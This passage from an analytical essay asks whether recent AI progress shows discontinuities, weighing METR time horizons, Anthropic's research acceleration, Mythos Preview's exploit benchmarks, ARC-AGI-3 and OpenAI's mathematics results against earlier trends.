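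The fourth metric, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, improved along a single straight line. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. AI companies had not focused their recent training on that kind of task, but had explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The targeted metrics jumped and the neglected one didn't, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the claim predicts. This isn't decisive, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone unnoticed, and because the extra training was itself a surge.

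The spread of reasoning models also shows why luck may not average out across rival companies. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, DeepSeek and Google released their own. DeepSeek's model scored three points higher than OpenAI's o1-mini. When every company quickly adopts the same idea, their research streams are strongly correlated.

### Task lengths double faster than before

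METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different metric. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023.

That is a change in growth rate. This metric is also one of the three for which Epoch AI's best description included a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that progress in 2025 had sped up without "any very large jumps", although companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

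The metric is noisy enough that it could easily hide a jump of several months' worth of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. By May 2026, METR was also warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short.

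METR has since added much longer tasks. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of them are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A smooth trend on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of AI research.

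### Anthropic's faster progress

The strongest recent sign of acceleration concerns one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

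A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate put Anthropic only 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend, and the gain built up over the year instead of arriving at once.

The effort behind it may have been much larger. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work, and Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who didn't work on the assessment, estimated how much extra research labour this implies.

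Better methods and more computing power both improve models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if only methods sped up, they must have advanced two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

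If that is roughly right, a tenfold increase in research labour produced faster growth but no sudden jump. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Better models also supply more of the labour, so cause and effect run in both directions.

The acceleration may be less widespread than it sounds. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model improved by about 23 points a year between November 2025 and June 2026, while the industry record stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Some of Anthropic's gain was catching up with OpenAI. But METR also saw data on unreleased models, so the public data may lag behind.

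### Seven months ahead at exploiting software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and compared the model with a linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

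The jump was in writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview could often write one that let an attacker run any program they liked, which earlier models could rarely do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but only continued improvement on standard hacking puzzles.

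It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The new model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

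So a count of flaws found would spike partly because of spending, while the exploit benchmarks show a real but modest jump in ability. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the company's effort went into exploits and how much into programming in general, so we can't tell from this case whether directed effort made the jump smaller or larger.

### Why the ten-year rule fails here

Seven months is about a seventeenth of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But some fields progress much more in a year than others, as the table shows. The last row uses a British government estimate, reported in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months.

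| Metric | Earlier rate | Seven months ahead of trend | Ten years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest bridge span, 1826–1929 | 1.1% a year | 0.7% better | 12% better |
| Chip density since 1973 | Doubles every 33 months | 1.2 times | 12 times |
| METR time horizon since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | 3 times | 250 million times |
| AI cyber capabilities | Doubles every 4 months | 3.4 times | 1 billion times |

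On METR's metric, a ten-year discontinuity would take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a human about 29,000 years. On Epoch AI's general index, one would be 140 points at the current rate, nearly four times the rise from GPT-4 to the latest record in the data. The absence of such a jump in recent AI is therefore almost no evidence for the claim.

It is more useful to compare the lead with the time people need to respond. Suppose a hospital needs six months to replace vulnerable software, and a forecaster expects a dangerous hacking model in nine. The hospital has three months to spare. If the model arrives seven months early, the hospital has only two months to prepare and is exposed for the other four. A navy in 1858 could have coped easily with a seven-month surprise in ship size.

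Small leads can also matter when a model crosses a threshold. Wiblin writes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs "don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact".

### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

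Scoring by percentage makes such a rise look more sudden than it is. Researchers often assume that steady gains in ability steadily raise the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The table shows an invented series of models that starts at 1% and improves at a constant rate on that scale.

| Months after launch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.6 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
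| Score | 1% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 79% |

This series has no sudden jump, yet four-fifths of the rise comes in the second half. A reader with only the first and last scores couldn't tell it apart from a series that does jump.

Scoring probably isn't the whole explanation. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, was 13.4% in early 2025 and 44.7% about a year later, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, though the model could use tools, so that score isn't strictly comparable. On the log-odds scale, these are steady gains of about 1.6 and 1.7 a year. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose at a rate of about 9 a year, more than five times as fast. But scores also rise faster on tests whose tasks are all about equally hard, so the two rates don't measure the same gain in ability.

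Directed effort is the other likely explanation. Some people had worked on this test before March, because the ARC Prize Foundation had released a preview in July 2025 with public games and a competition for AI agents. The full launch probably attracted much more work. Tailoring the setup to a model can also raise scores a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores on the previous version of the test had also risen quickly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra.

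Progress on ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks more like scores on a new metric catching up with abilities that models were already gaining than like a break in a long trend. This would fit the idea that neglected metrics improve suddenly once people start working on them, but the test had fully launched only eight months earlier, so it can't show much about neglect. A fair trial would need scores from every major model in between and an estimate of how much work went into improving performance on this test in particular.

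### Mathematics without an earlier trend

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported. The unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

This was an enormous advance for mathematics, but we don't know how big a jump it was from earlier models, because no one had measured how they did on the same problems. The improvement was ordinary if the previous model would have made progress on 5% of them, but extraordinary if it would have managed only 0.01%. Releasing hundreds of results on one day also makes progress look more sudden than it was, since the work must have taken longer than a day.

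The amount of earlier effort is just as unclear. Mathematicians had worked on some famous problems for decades, and if that work counts, these results would be a leap in a heavily researched field. But getting AI to solve large numbers of open problems was a much newer aim.

Researchers could still reconstruct the missing trend, which is rarely possible with older technologies. Developers can usually rerun old models, so they could give each major model since 2023 the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompt and computing budget. They would have to use versions trained before October 2026, because later ones may have seen the answers.

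### How the AI cases sort

The leads below are in years of earlier progress, so they favour the claim in fast-moving fields.

| Case | Earlier effort on the metric | Lead over the trend | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | Sustained | About 4 years | Fits |
| Go strength | Low, then a surge | 5 to 11 years | Fits, but so would a surge |
| AlexNet | High in the field, low for the method | About 5 years, from two readings | Can't decide |
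| General ability, September 2024 | High and rising fast | 9 months to 2 years | Against frequency, but too small to refute size |
| General ability since then | High and rising fast | At most about 6 weeks | Fits |
| Targeted metrics compared with WeirdML | High compared with low | A jump compared with none | Against, weakly |
| Anthropic's acceleration | A surge in AI labour | About 0.9 years, built up over a year | Can't decide |
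| Mythos Preview's exploits | Unknown | About 7 months | Can't decide |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Some after the July 2025 preview, probably little | No earlier trend | Can't decide |
| OpenAI's mathematics | High for people, unclear for AI | No earlier trend | Can't decide |
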